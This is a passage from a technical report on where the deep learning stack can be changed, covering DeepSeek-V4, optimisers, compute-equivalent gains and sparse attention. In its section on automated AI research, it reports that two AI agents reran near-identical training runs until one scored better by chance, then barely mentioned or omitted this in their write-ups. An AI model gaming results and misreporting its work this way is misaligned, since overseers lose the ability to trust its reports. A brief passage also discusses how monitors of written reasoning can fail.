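# Where the deep learning stack can be changed: architecture, optimiser and foundations

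## The layers of a frontier AI system

A frontier AI system is a large neural network together with the chips that run it, the procedure that trained it and the software that puts it to use. Engineers call this arrangement a stack, because each layer depends on the ones beneath it. The network is usually a language model, which takes text and computes a probability for every possible next token (roughly a word or part of one). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers that start random. Training adjusts them in small steps so that the network predicts text well. Almost every frontier language model is a version of the transformer, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017.

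DeepSeek-V4 is a useful example because outsiders can inspect nearly every layer of it. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the model's parameters and a long technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model launched on 24 April in a large version, Pro, and a smaller one, Flash, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*. DeepSeek estimated that the model's reasoning trailed the best closed models of that spring by three to six months. A successor, V4.1, followed in September with the same kinds of layer.

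### One token through a transformer

A tokeniser cuts the text "The capital of France is" into entries from a fixed vocabulary, about 128,000 of them in DeepSeek-V4. An embedding table then supplies a vector (a list of numbers) for each entry, with 7,168 numbers per vector in V4-Pro. At this point the vector for "is" is the same in every sentence. It starts to depend on the surrounding text in the 61 network layers that follow, each of which performs attention and a feed-forward step.

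Attention lets a token draw information from the tokens before it. From the vector for "is" the layer computes a query q, and from each token j up to that point a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ. The match between query and key decides how much of each value comes through:

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ, with wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the length of a key. The weights wⱼ add up to one, so the output is an average of the values, with more weight on relevant tokens, which here might be "capital" and "France". Each layer computes many of these averages in parallel, in units called heads. V4-Pro has 128 heads per layer.

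The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again. Long texts take a lot of memory and computation because the cache grows with every token and, in plain attention, each new token has to be matched against all of it. vLLM, an open-source project for serving language models, estimates that a single text of a million tokens would need 83.9 gibibytes of cache with a design like DeepSeek's previous model, and 9.62 gibibytes with V4, which compresses older stretches of text before storing them.

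The feed-forward step works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to return the vector to its original length. Most of the model's parameters are in this step. DeepSeek uses a mixture of experts so that the model can have many parameters but use only some of them for each token. Each layer of V4-Pro has 384 parallel feed-forward networks, called experts, and a routing function picks six of them for each token. One further expert processes every token. DeepSeek reports that the model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion, about 3 per cent, are active for each token.

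Each operation adds its output to the token's vector, x ← x + F(x), instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed. This running sum is the residual path, which DeepSeek-V4 widens into four parallel streams. After the last layer, a prediction head turns the final vector for "is" into 128,000 scores, one per vocabulary entry, and rescales them into probabilities. The system picks a token, perhaps "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

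### One training step

Before any training, the model gives "Paris" a probability of around 1 in 128,000. The loss measures the model's error as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. The loss is about 11.8 for an untrained model, 0.69 when the probability is one half, and zero when the probability is one. The model predicts the next token at every position in the text at once, and each training step averages the loss over a batch of up to 94.4 million tokens for V4-Pro.

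The next step is to compute the gradient, which records how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. Measuring this one parameter at a time would take 1.6 trillion runs of the model. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass. It first computes how the loss depends on the last layer's output, then uses the chain rule to compute how the loss depends on that layer's parameters and input. That input is the output of the layer before, so the same calculation repeats down to the embedding. The residual path helps here too, because part of the error signal passes back through each addition unchanged and does not fade over 61 layers.

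*Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) notes that backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the forward pass, so the system has to keep them in memory until the backward pass uses them. DeepSeek saves memory by discarding some of these results and recomputing them when needed, which adds computation.

An optimiser then turns the gradient into new parameter values. The simplest rule is θ ← θ − ηg, which moves each parameter θ against its slope g, scaled by the learning rate η. AdamW, for years the standard optimiser for language models, keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each parameter its own step size. DeepSeek trained most of V4 with Muon, a newer rule that treats each weight matrix as a whole. V4-Pro's pretraining, the long first run on general text, covered 33 trillion tokens.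 That would take about 350,000 steps at the maximum batch size, but some batches were smaller, so the true number is somewhat higher.

### From chips to agents

From the bottom up, the layers of V4-Pro look like this.

| Layer | Its job | In DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and number formats | Arithmetic, at a chosen precision | Runs on Nvidia and Huawei chips; 4-bit expert parameters |
| Kernels and parallel software | Run each operation on a chip; split the work over many chips | Fused kernels; experts spread across chips |
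| Architecture | The fixed plan of computation | Transformer with 61 layers; 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion active |
| Objective and data | What the model learns to predict, and from what | The next token and one beyond it; 33 trillion tokens |
| Gradient computation | Finds the slope for every parameter | Backpropagation, with partial recomputation |
| Optimiser | Turns slopes into updates | Muon for most parameters, AdamW for the rest |
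| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Shape behaviour after pretraining | Specialist models, merged by distillation |
| Serving and agent software | Answers users; lets the model act | On-disk cache; sandboxes for running commands |

Number formats belong with the chips because chipmakers build circuits for particular formats. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, but it occupies a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained the experts to work with this lower precision. Only the chips are missing from the public record. Huawei said its chips were used for part of V4-Flash's training, Baptista reported for Reuters, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had trained V4 on Nvidia chips.

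A kernel is a small program that carries out an operation on the chip. V4's architecture would otherwise have run as hundreds of tiny operations, so DeepSeek replaced most of them with fused kernels, each of which does several operations at once. The model is also too big for one chip, so its experts are placed on different chips and tokens have to move between them. DeepSeek scheduled this communication to overlap with arithmetic, which made general inference (running the finished model) 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong unfused versions, without changing the model.

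Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Fine-tuning then trains it to answer questions and carry out tasks. This later round of training is much smaller, but it also uses a loss, a gradient and an optimiser. For V4, DeepSeek first made specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. Each started from the pretrained model and was trained on good examples in its area, then by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a test or a judging model scores them, and the optimiser makes high-scoring attempts more probable. Distillation then merged more than ten specialists into one student model. The student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at every token towards those of the specialists, with a weight for each specialist.

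The 2025 survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* describes the most capable systems as products of joint design, with models designed to suit the chips and compilers built for those models. The survey rightly treats this as good engineering. Joint design also means that a change at one layer usually affects others.

### Three places where an alternative can enter

Researchers can change this stack's architecture, its optimiser, or its foundations, which are backpropagation and the fitted parameters.

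A new architecture does not change the objective, the data or backpropagation, but it does require changes to the kernels and parallel software below it and to the serving and reinforcement-learning code above it. For instance, DeepSeek V4's wider residual path means that chips holding successive parts of the network must pass four streams between them instead of one. Even after DeepSeek rewrote the kernels and the schedule, the wider path added 6.7 per cent to the time of a training pipeline stage.

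Higher up the stack, the cache caused the trouble. Serving programs commonly store it in pages of equal size, a scheme known as PagedAttention, but V4's mixture of attention types breaks the assumptions behind that scheme. Engineers at vLLM fitted five kinds of cached data into three page sizes. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) describes how a second open-source team needed a new method for reusing the cache between requests and had to rebuild most of the operations in its reinforcement-learning code. With DeepSeek's help, that team still had everything running on launch day. V4.1 then changed the cache again. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day‑0 Support for DeepSeek‑V4.1* (2026) describes layers that share compressed entries and have to keep incomplete pairs of tokens between steps.

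Changing a model's architecture takes substantial work, but developers now do it often. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, the Chinese company Moonshot released the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 in July 2026 and by November had replaced the attention design in 24 of its 93 layers.

A new optimiser requires fewer changes than a new architecture. The finished model has the same form whichever optimiser trained it, so only the training software has to change, not the serving software. Large training runs save memory by splitting the optimiser's records across chips, a method called ZeRO. AdamW updates each number on its own, so its records can be split at any point, but Muon needs the gradient of a whole matrix. DeepSeek therefore assigned complete matrices to the chips, using a packing algorithm to balance the load. For the parameters outside the experts, the padding typically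 added less than 10 per cent to memory use.

The optimiser and the architecture are not as separate as they appear in the table. For V4.1, DeepSeek applied Muon to each attention head separately and found that this worked better. It also adopted another Muon-like rule for a newly added group of parameters, because Adam's records would have used too much memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) presents these changes as fitting the optimiser to the new architecture.

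When the foundations change, how much of the rest of the stack must be replaced depends on how deep the change is. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) sorts the alternatives to backpropagation by whether they keep the existing network. Some replace only the backward sweep, so the architecture and serving software can stay, but fine-tuning and reinforcement learning also need the new rule because both use gradients. Others require a different kind of model, and little apart from the data carries over. The paper finds no family of methods that drops all of backpropagation's assumptions while keeping deep learning's scale and generality.

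The lower layers affect that result. Graphics chips are good at large, regular matrix multiplications, and a transformer consists mostly of those. The researcher Sara Hooker calls this the hardware lottery. Ideas that suit the available chips get more experiments and better tools, and then look inevitable. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) applies the argument to transformers, but notes that it does not make any alternative superior. The argument does mean that poor results from an unusual method are partly evidence about tooling.

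*Data-Driven Variational Basis Learning Beyond Neural Networks* (2026), for example, proposes a language model with no neural network in it. Training alternates between smaller problems, some of which may have exact solutions. But the steps tend to run one after another, while a transformer's run in parallel, and the paper acknowledges that matching the transformer's speed would take substantial new engineering. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) considers the same dependence between model and hardware, starting from the hardware. Hardware that computed with light passing through structured glass would probably need a model with a different mathematical form from the transformer.

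DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips gives some idea of how much work it takes to change the bottom layers. DeepSeek spent months with Huawei and another chip designer rewriting parts of V4's underlying code, according to *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (Reuters, 2026), citing The Information. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that Huawei versions of DeepSeek's main kernel and communication libraries came out only on 30 September. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, fully on Huawei hardware in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). All this work is to move a transformer from one matrix-multiplying chip to another. A learner not based on matrix multiplication would need comparable work, without an already successful model to justify the effort.

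### Adding on top or replacing the base

Given those costs, many developers add to the top of the stack instead. These additions can greatly improve performance. V4-Pro can answer at once or write out long reasoning first. On the February 2026 problems of HMMT, a mathematics competition, it scored 31.7 per cent when answering at once and 95.2 per cent when reasoning at maximum effort. The same parameters produced both scores, and the difference came from reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use.

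However, additions inherit the base's weaknesses. Long reasoning fills the key-value cache, and an agent working through a large software project fills it faster. Agent software does not change how much the cache grows per token, whereas a new attention design can. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same 1.6 trillion parameters that pretraining set, so the resulting model is no easier to interpret.

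Replacing the base of the stack is meant to remove a limit permanently, but the layers built on it are lost until someone rebuilds them. Few groups attempt this. One is François Chollet's lab Ndea, which The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns* describes as pairing deep learning with a search for programs. Ndea still uses deep learning to guide the search, so the replacement can be partial.

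### What it means to control such a system

People usually change a layer to make the system more capable or cheaper. The change may also affect controllability, which is how well people can understand, monitor, correct and limit what the system does. A system can do well on one of these and badly on another.

Understanding means knowing which computation produced a behaviour, well enough to predict what will happen in a new case. DeepSeek's engineers stopped sudden jumps in V4's loss by using slightly out-of-date parameters to choose experts and by capping extreme values inside the experts, but they say they do not fully understand why either fix works.

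Monitoring means watching the system and noticing trouble in time. V4 writes its reasoning as text before it answers, and DeepSeek's sandbox platform logs every command an agent runs and its result, so engineers can replay a session. The log reliably records what the agent did. The written reasoning is weaker evidence, because nothing in the architecture forces the text to match the computation behind the answer.

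Correcting means changing a behaviour after training without damaging the model's other behaviours, and for models of this kind the main tool is more fine-tuning. Bounding means ensuring that certain things cannot happen whatever the parameters are. V4's virtual machines do this from outside the network by restricting what an agent's commands can reach, but they do not limit what the network computes.

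The points of entry affect these four abilities very differently. A new optimiser leaves all the tools working, even if the model learns different things. An architecture that reasoned in internal vectors would remove the text that monitors read. Foundations without gradients would rule out correcting the model by fine-tuning, though if the learner produced a short program, people might be able to read it and repair it by hand.

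## How the value of a change is measured

Replacing part of the stack can take months of engineering, so developers want a rough estimate of the benefit beforehand. For training, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a change cuts the computation needed to reach the same performance. If the old method needs 3 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 10²¹, the gain is 3×. Developers can use this measure to compare very different changes, such as a new attention design and a cleaner dataset.

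### Why the gain can depend on scale

Some of a language model's loss never goes away, because nobody can predict every next word of a text. The rest, the reducible loss, shrinks roughly as a power of the compute C spent on training. Suppose it is a·C^(−α) for the old method and b·C^(−β) for the new one. A developer who spends C on the old method could reach the same loss by spending C′ on the new one, where

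b·C′^(−β) = a·C^(−α)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the gain:

C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) · C^(1−α/β)

If the two exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every value of C. If β is even slightly larger than α, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain keeps growing. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.06, the gain grows as C^(1/6), so a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 3.2. A method with a 2× gain in a university experiment of 10¹⁹ operations would have a 20× gain in a training run of 10²⁵, provided both curves held their shape that far.

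### Where the gains since 2012 came from

Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that figure from the gains of individual innovations. They took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, swapped one component at a time for an older or rival version, and measured the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

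| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the vector before each operation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the non-linear function | 1.17× |
| Best instead of worst learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

The gains do not multiply, either. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, which reads tokens one at a time, carries a fixed-size memory forward, and was the main kind of language network before the transformer. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains predicted 21.7 times. They suggest that components suit the designs they were developed in. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes.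 The size of the shortfall depends on how it is measured. Undoing four newer components at once reduced efficiency by a factor of 1.33 on the fitted curves, against a predicted 3.55, but by a factor of 2.7 when they compared individual training runs.

They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer. With these values, the gain in the formula above grows roughly as C^0.28. A transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so those components seem to give a roughly constant gain.

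The other scale-dependent change that Gundlach and colleagues identified is in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 rule put most of any increase in compute into parameters. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 increases parameters and data in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues used published formulas to calculate the benefit of switching rules, but did not test it, and they had to assume that developers had followed first one rule and then the other.

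Extending these estimates to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a 2023 training budget, gives a total gain of 3,360×. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, the new division of compute 3.7, and everything else 2.6. Because the gains multiply, the fair way to compare their shares is by logarithm. The first two, which depend on scale, then account for 88 per cent of the total.

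The growth from 7.9× to 29× was measured, but the 88 per cent depends on extending the curves about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiments, which used only around 10¹⁷ operations. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860× with the curves fixed to match the results at 10¹⁶ operations, and from 17× to 2.16 million× without that constraint. The total is therefore very uncertain, although the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, discussing an earlier version of the paper, adds that the dependence on scale might itself change with scale.

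The LSTM may also have been less well tuned than the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both but found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. Better settings could narrow the gap. In one check, removing dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

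### A gain compared with what?

When the gain from a change depends on scale, the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the baseline. Consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last but otherwise unchanged. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 per cent a year, while their gain over a transformer without experts would stay at 2×. Measuring against the LSTM therefore shows rapid algorithmic progress even though the algorithm is the same throughout. A claim that algorithms improve threefold each year means little unless it specifies the baseline and the scale.

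Even the constant 2× gain for mixture of experts, which comes from earlier literature, is probably wrong. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two scaling studies in which the gain rises with compute. The gain is 7× at 10²² operations in one study and 20× at only 10²⁰ in the other, so it is unclear how fast it rises.

The definition also doesn't specify what counts as the same performance. Loss works when every model is tested on the same text, but not when the change is to the training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026) combined public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer recipes gave a gain of 3.7× and the newer data 12×. These gains didn't multiply either. Their product is 44×, but the measured joint improvement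 was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years.

Architecture may still be important at the frontier despite that result. Small models benefit more from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity for anything else, and some of the architectural changes were meant for larger models or longer texts than the experiment used. Many changes are useful because they keep very large training runs from breaking down. A compute-equivalent gain cannot measure that benefit, because if the old method never reaches the target, there is no amount of compute to compare with.

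### One number for many changes

Companies usually publish a single figure for everything they changed between two models. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an "approximate 2.5× improvement in overall scaling efficiency" over the earlier Kimi K2. The company attributes the improvement to two architectural changes, a sparser mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. It also changed the optimiser, which now treats each attention head separately. The *Kimi K3* model card lists the same 2.5× under "New Architecture", without mentioning data or training recipes.

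Copying Kimi K3's architecture could give much less than the 2.5× its model card suggests. Given how much the data contributed in the 2019 to 2025 experiment, the new data could account for a large part of Kimi K3's improvement. To find out, Moonshot would have to train models with the old data and the new architecture, and others with the new data and the old architecture. Even those runs would not give each change a fixed share of the 2.5×, because gains overlap. If each change were worth 1.8× alone and the two together 2.5×, whichever one Moonshot added second would appear to be worth only 1.4×.

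The announcement does not define scaling efficiency either. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains it as model improvement for a given amount of compute, which is different from compute saved for a given level of performance. On a curve with an exponent of 0.06, reaching the same loss with 2.5 times less compute is equivalent to a reducible loss about 5 per cent lower at the same compute. Moonshot's figure is best read as a rough compute-equivalent gain for the whole package, at a scale the announcement does not give.

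### The hardware lottery

An operation count gives every operation equal weight, but chips perform some much faster than others. A method that halves the number of operations but runs them at 40 per cent of the original speed makes training take 25 per cent longer. Conversely, FlashAttention, a faster way of running attention on graphics chips, saves time and energy without reducing the operation count, so it has no compute-equivalent gain.

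Such differences in speed drive Hooker's hardware lottery, in which ideas succeed partly because they suit the available chips. Neural networks are among her examples. Researchers had backpropagation by the 1980s, but deep networks succeeded only after graphics chips, built for video games, turned out to be good at the matrix arithmetic they need. In 2012 Google researchers trained a well-known image network on 16,000 processor cores. The idea had hardly changed a year later, but graphics chips had made it affordable, and another group used them to train a network of similar size on a few machines.

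The transformer benefited in a similar way, because its parallel computation keeps a graphics chip busy, while an LSTM must process text in order. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by counting operations rather than hours, so the chips' efficiency at parallel work cannot explain the transformer's steeper curve. The lottery may still have affected the result indirectly, because transformers received years of tuning that LSTMs did not.

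Judging a new method therefore requires two numbers, the operations it saves and the speed it reaches on real chips. A low speed may improve with better software. Kimi K3's new attention design did not fit the usual way of reusing cached text between requests, so Moonshot AI itself wrote the missing code for vLLM. Late in K3's development, an early version of the model also did most of the team's kernel optimisation. If AI makes fast kernels easier to write, unusual methods will lose less often for lack of software, though they will still run on circuits designed for matrix multiplication.

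### Searching for new methods automatically

AI agents can also search for new methods. In the simplest arrangement, an agent edits a training program, runs it for a short time and keeps the edit if the score improves. Latent.Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) describes how the researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to make about 700 changes to the code for a small language model. The agent found about 20 improvements that worked together, and they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

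Stash's *RSI for ML research itself* reports that evolutionary search, which makes variants of the best programs found so far, has beaten human experts on two small training tasks. Training the idea generator by reinforcement learning worked less well because it made the ideas too alike. Two stock solutions made up 51 of 128 sampled ideas at the start and 119 of 128 by the end.

Inventing a method is harder than improving a program. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models' ability to invent methods. The target was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent technique for the later stages of training in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat.

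Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of it, but Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques, and the method slowed training considerably. When Epoch compared scores at similar running times and counted only improvements within the rules, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Fable 5's method did not help. Both agents had also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups or left it out. Newer models that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper did better, but still fell short of the original result.

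This test covered only one technique, so it is weak evidence of how often agents would succeed elsewhere. A separate study had a similar result. Researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the human authors of those papers rejected both of the agents' papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then quickly dropped them after tests on poor or artificial data. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them judge the work more harshly.

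Dropping ideas after a small-scale test is a particular problem when gains depend on scale. Suppose the old method has the earlier exponent of 0.05, the new one has 0.06, and the two are equally good at 10¹⁸ operations. At 10¹⁵ the new method needs about three times as much compute as the old one, so any search at that size will discard it, even though it needs only a tenth as much at 10²⁴.

Ideas can also succeed in small tests and fail later. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The Chinese developer MiniMax found this with a form of attention that uses less compute, and in benchmarks of optimisers, gains have also shrunk as scale increased. Forethought cites a paper which found that data filtering helps when compute is scarce but does harm when there is enough of it.

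The remedy is to test each idea at several sizes and compare the slopes, but this is expensive and needs a wide range of sizes. With the exponents above, a tenfold increase in compute changes the gain by a factor of only 1.5, which a badly chosen learning rate could easily hide. Larger experiments make methods whose gains grow with compute much easier to spot. Forethought points out that if nobody had yet discovered the transformer, even a clumsy version would now obviously beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100× instead of the 1,000× possible with a good one. Groups with the most compute therefore have an advantage in finding these methods as well as in using them.

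## Changes that keep the transformer

Several of the largest open models of 2026 differ from the 2017 transformer in how they use earlier text, how many experts they contain and how information passes between layers. They are still transformers because each change replaces one operation and keeps the overall design.

### Choosing which tokens to read

In plain attention, each token takes a weighted average over all the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. Most of those tokens add almost nothing to the average. Sparse attention skips them, but it has to decide which to skip without doing the full calculation first. Older designs used a fixed pattern, such as attending only to the most recent few thousand tokens, and missed anything relevant further back.

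DeepSeek's method, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, makes the choice depend on the content. In DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), a small extra network called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ(t) · ReLU(qⱼ(t)·k(s))

The indexer computes several short queries qⱼ from the current token and one short key k from each earlier token. ReLU turns negative matches into zero, and the weights wⱼ determine how much each query counts. The layer then keeps the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, about 2 per cent of a 100,000-token text, and runs ordinary attention on only those.

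DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. It first froze everything else and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to predict where full attention would put its weight. Then it turned on token selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. In this second stage, the indexer's loss covers only the tokens it has selected, so it gets no direct signal about a relevant token it missed. Despite this risk, V3.2's experimental version performed about as well as its predecessor in DeepSeek's tests and in user votes, and scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents.

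With DSA, the compute needed for attention no longer grows quadratically with text length, but the compute needed for selection still does, because the indexer scores every earlier token for every new one. The indexer needs little compute only because it has few heads and uses 8-bit arithmetic. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues calculate in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that the indexer in V3.2 needs more operations than the main attention once a text passes about 52,000 tokens, and 16 times as many at a million tokens. They work for Subquadratic, a start-up with a rival method, and their count gives all operations equal weight. According to *IndexCache* (2026), each indexer operation takes roughly a tenth as much compute as a main attention operation. On that basis, the indexer would start to need more compute than the main attention somewhere between 512,000 and a million tokens, which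 is still within the range that current models offer.

The indexer also runs separately in every layer, and *IndexCache* proposes letting several layers share one selection. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) tested how far such sharing can go in V3.2. When it kept one indexer in eight, scores on three long-text benchmarks fell by 0.1 to 0.7 points, which is within the noise. When it kept one in 32, the score on the hardest benchmark fell by 29.8 points, although extra training reduced the drop to 5.2. *HISA* (2026) keeps the indexer in each layer but gives it a hierarchical search. The indexer is easy to replace because the rest of the layer needs only the list of selected tokens. Sharing indexers cuts the computation for selection to a fraction of what it was, but that computation still grows with the square of the text length.

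### DeepSeek-V4's two kinds of attention

DeepSeek-V4 compresses the text before searching it. Its layers alternate between two designs. In compressed sparse attention, the layer merges every four tokens into one cache entry. Each entry is an average, with learned weights, of those four tokens and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. The indexer then scores the entries, and V4-Pro selects 1,024 of them. In heavily compressed attention, the layer merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries.

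After V4-Pro has read a million tokens, a compressed sparse layer holds 250,000 entries, and the indexer scores them all to choose the 1,024 the layer reads. A heavily compressed layer holds about 7,800 entries and reads them all. The model therefore gets a few passages in fair detail and a coarse view of the whole text. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, partly because a token cannot use the compressed entry for its own unfinished group.

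*DeepSeek-V4* estimates that, at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10 per cent as much cache. For the smaller V4-Flash, the estimates are 10 and 7 per cent. A million tokens is well beyond the longest texts on which DeepSeek had trained V3.2, which were 128,000 tokens. The estimates also reflect changes other than the new attention. V4-Pro uses more active parameters than V3.2, which raises computation, and lower-precision arithmetic in the indexer, which reduces it.

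Both designs remain quadratic. Compression divides the number of entries by 4 or by 128, but the model still has to compare each new token with all of them. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with dense attention for its first trillion tokens and V4-Pro for longer, and introduced sparse attention when training texts reached 64,000 tokens.

Other developers have taken up DSA. Raschka reports that Moonshot's November model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, uses it in the 24 layers that used full attention in Kimi K3. The other 69 layers use a recurrent operation with a fixed-size memory.

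### Subquadratic's claim of linear selection

Subquadratic, a company based in Miami, claims to have removed the quadratic step. Its Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA) also selects tokens by content, but the company says the computation needed to select them grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Ramirez and colleagues describe what SSA is meant to achieve but not how it works, so outsiders have to judge it by its results.

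*Not All Attention Is Equal* (Singh, 2026) describes two earlier models that select tokens using compute that grows more slowly than the square of the sequence length. The Reformer finds matching tokens by hashing, and the Routing Transformer sorts tokens into clusters. At practical lengths, the overhead of hashing or clustering cancels much of the gain. Subquadratic would have to keep that overhead low without losing relevant tokens.

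The measured speeds fit the claim fairly well. Subquadratic hired the data firm Appen to test SSA. *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel* (Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh, 2026) found it 56 times faster at a million tokens than FlashAttention-2, a standard program for full attention. Ramirez and colleagues put the length at which the two are equally fast near 16,000 tokens. A million tokens is about 64 times longer, so a perfectly linear method would be about 64 times faster there. However, a quadratic step that takes very little compute could go unnoticed at a million tokens and still take up most of the running time at twelve million.

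The comparison with DeepSeek is weaker. Ramirez and colleagues calculate that SSA needs 17 times fewer operations per layer than DSA at a million tokens. But at every length, their figure for SSA's whole layer equals their figure for DSA's attention step without its indexer. They seem to count no operations for SSA's selection step, and the amount of computation that step needs is the point in dispute.

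The company reports that its model SubQ 1.1 Small found a single planted fact in 98 per cent (49 of 50) of twelve-million-token texts. This task needs no reasoning. Press accounts differ on how much of this result Appen confirmed. Verdict writes that Appen reported near-perfect retrieval at six and twelve million tokens, while Clubic's *Une startup affirme avoir une IA plus rapide et moins chère* says Appen's tests stopped at two million. Clubic adds that the testers had the source code for the speed test but no access to the model's parameters.

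The launch in May drew a lot of scepticism. One engineer wrote that SubQ was either the biggest breakthrough since the transformer or the Theranos of AI, a reference to the blood-testing company whose founder was convicted of fraud. Will Depue, a former OpenAI researcher, said the public evidence did not justify Subquadratic's claim to have solved quadratic attention. The company has since conceded that it did not train the model from scratch. Its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) describes taking an existing open model, replacing its attention and training it on about a trillion more tokens.

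That concession weakens the company's claim to a new class of language model and means SubQ's coding and science scores depend a good deal on another developer's pretraining. It is not evidence against SSA, since DeepSeek also introduced DSA by converting a finished model.

A newer model, Savant, is easier to check because it is available through a public interface. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that it produces its first token after 10.28 seconds for a million-token text and 45.00 seconds for four million. Four times the text takes 4.4 times as long, whereas a model dominated by quadratic work would take nearly 16 times as long. At four million tokens, Savant scores 92.6 per cent on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that includes tracing chains of references as well as finding facts. Savant accepts up to four million tokens, a third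 of what the company advertised in May. Co-founder Alex Whedon said customers needed time to get used to such long inputs (Dotson, *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, 2026).

Near-linear scaling up to a few million tokens now looks plausible. It is much less clear whether SSA selects as well as DSA. Testing this would require putting both into the same base model, training them on the same data and evaluating them at the same lengths.

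### Many small experts

Attention determines the cost of long texts, but most of a model's parameters are in its experts. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, give the standard rule for choosing among them. A matrix R, with one row per expert, turns the token's vector x into a score for each expert. The router keeps the k highest scores and rescales them into weights g that add up to one:

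g(x) = softmax(TopK(Rx)), output = Σᵢ gᵢ(x)·fᵢ(x)

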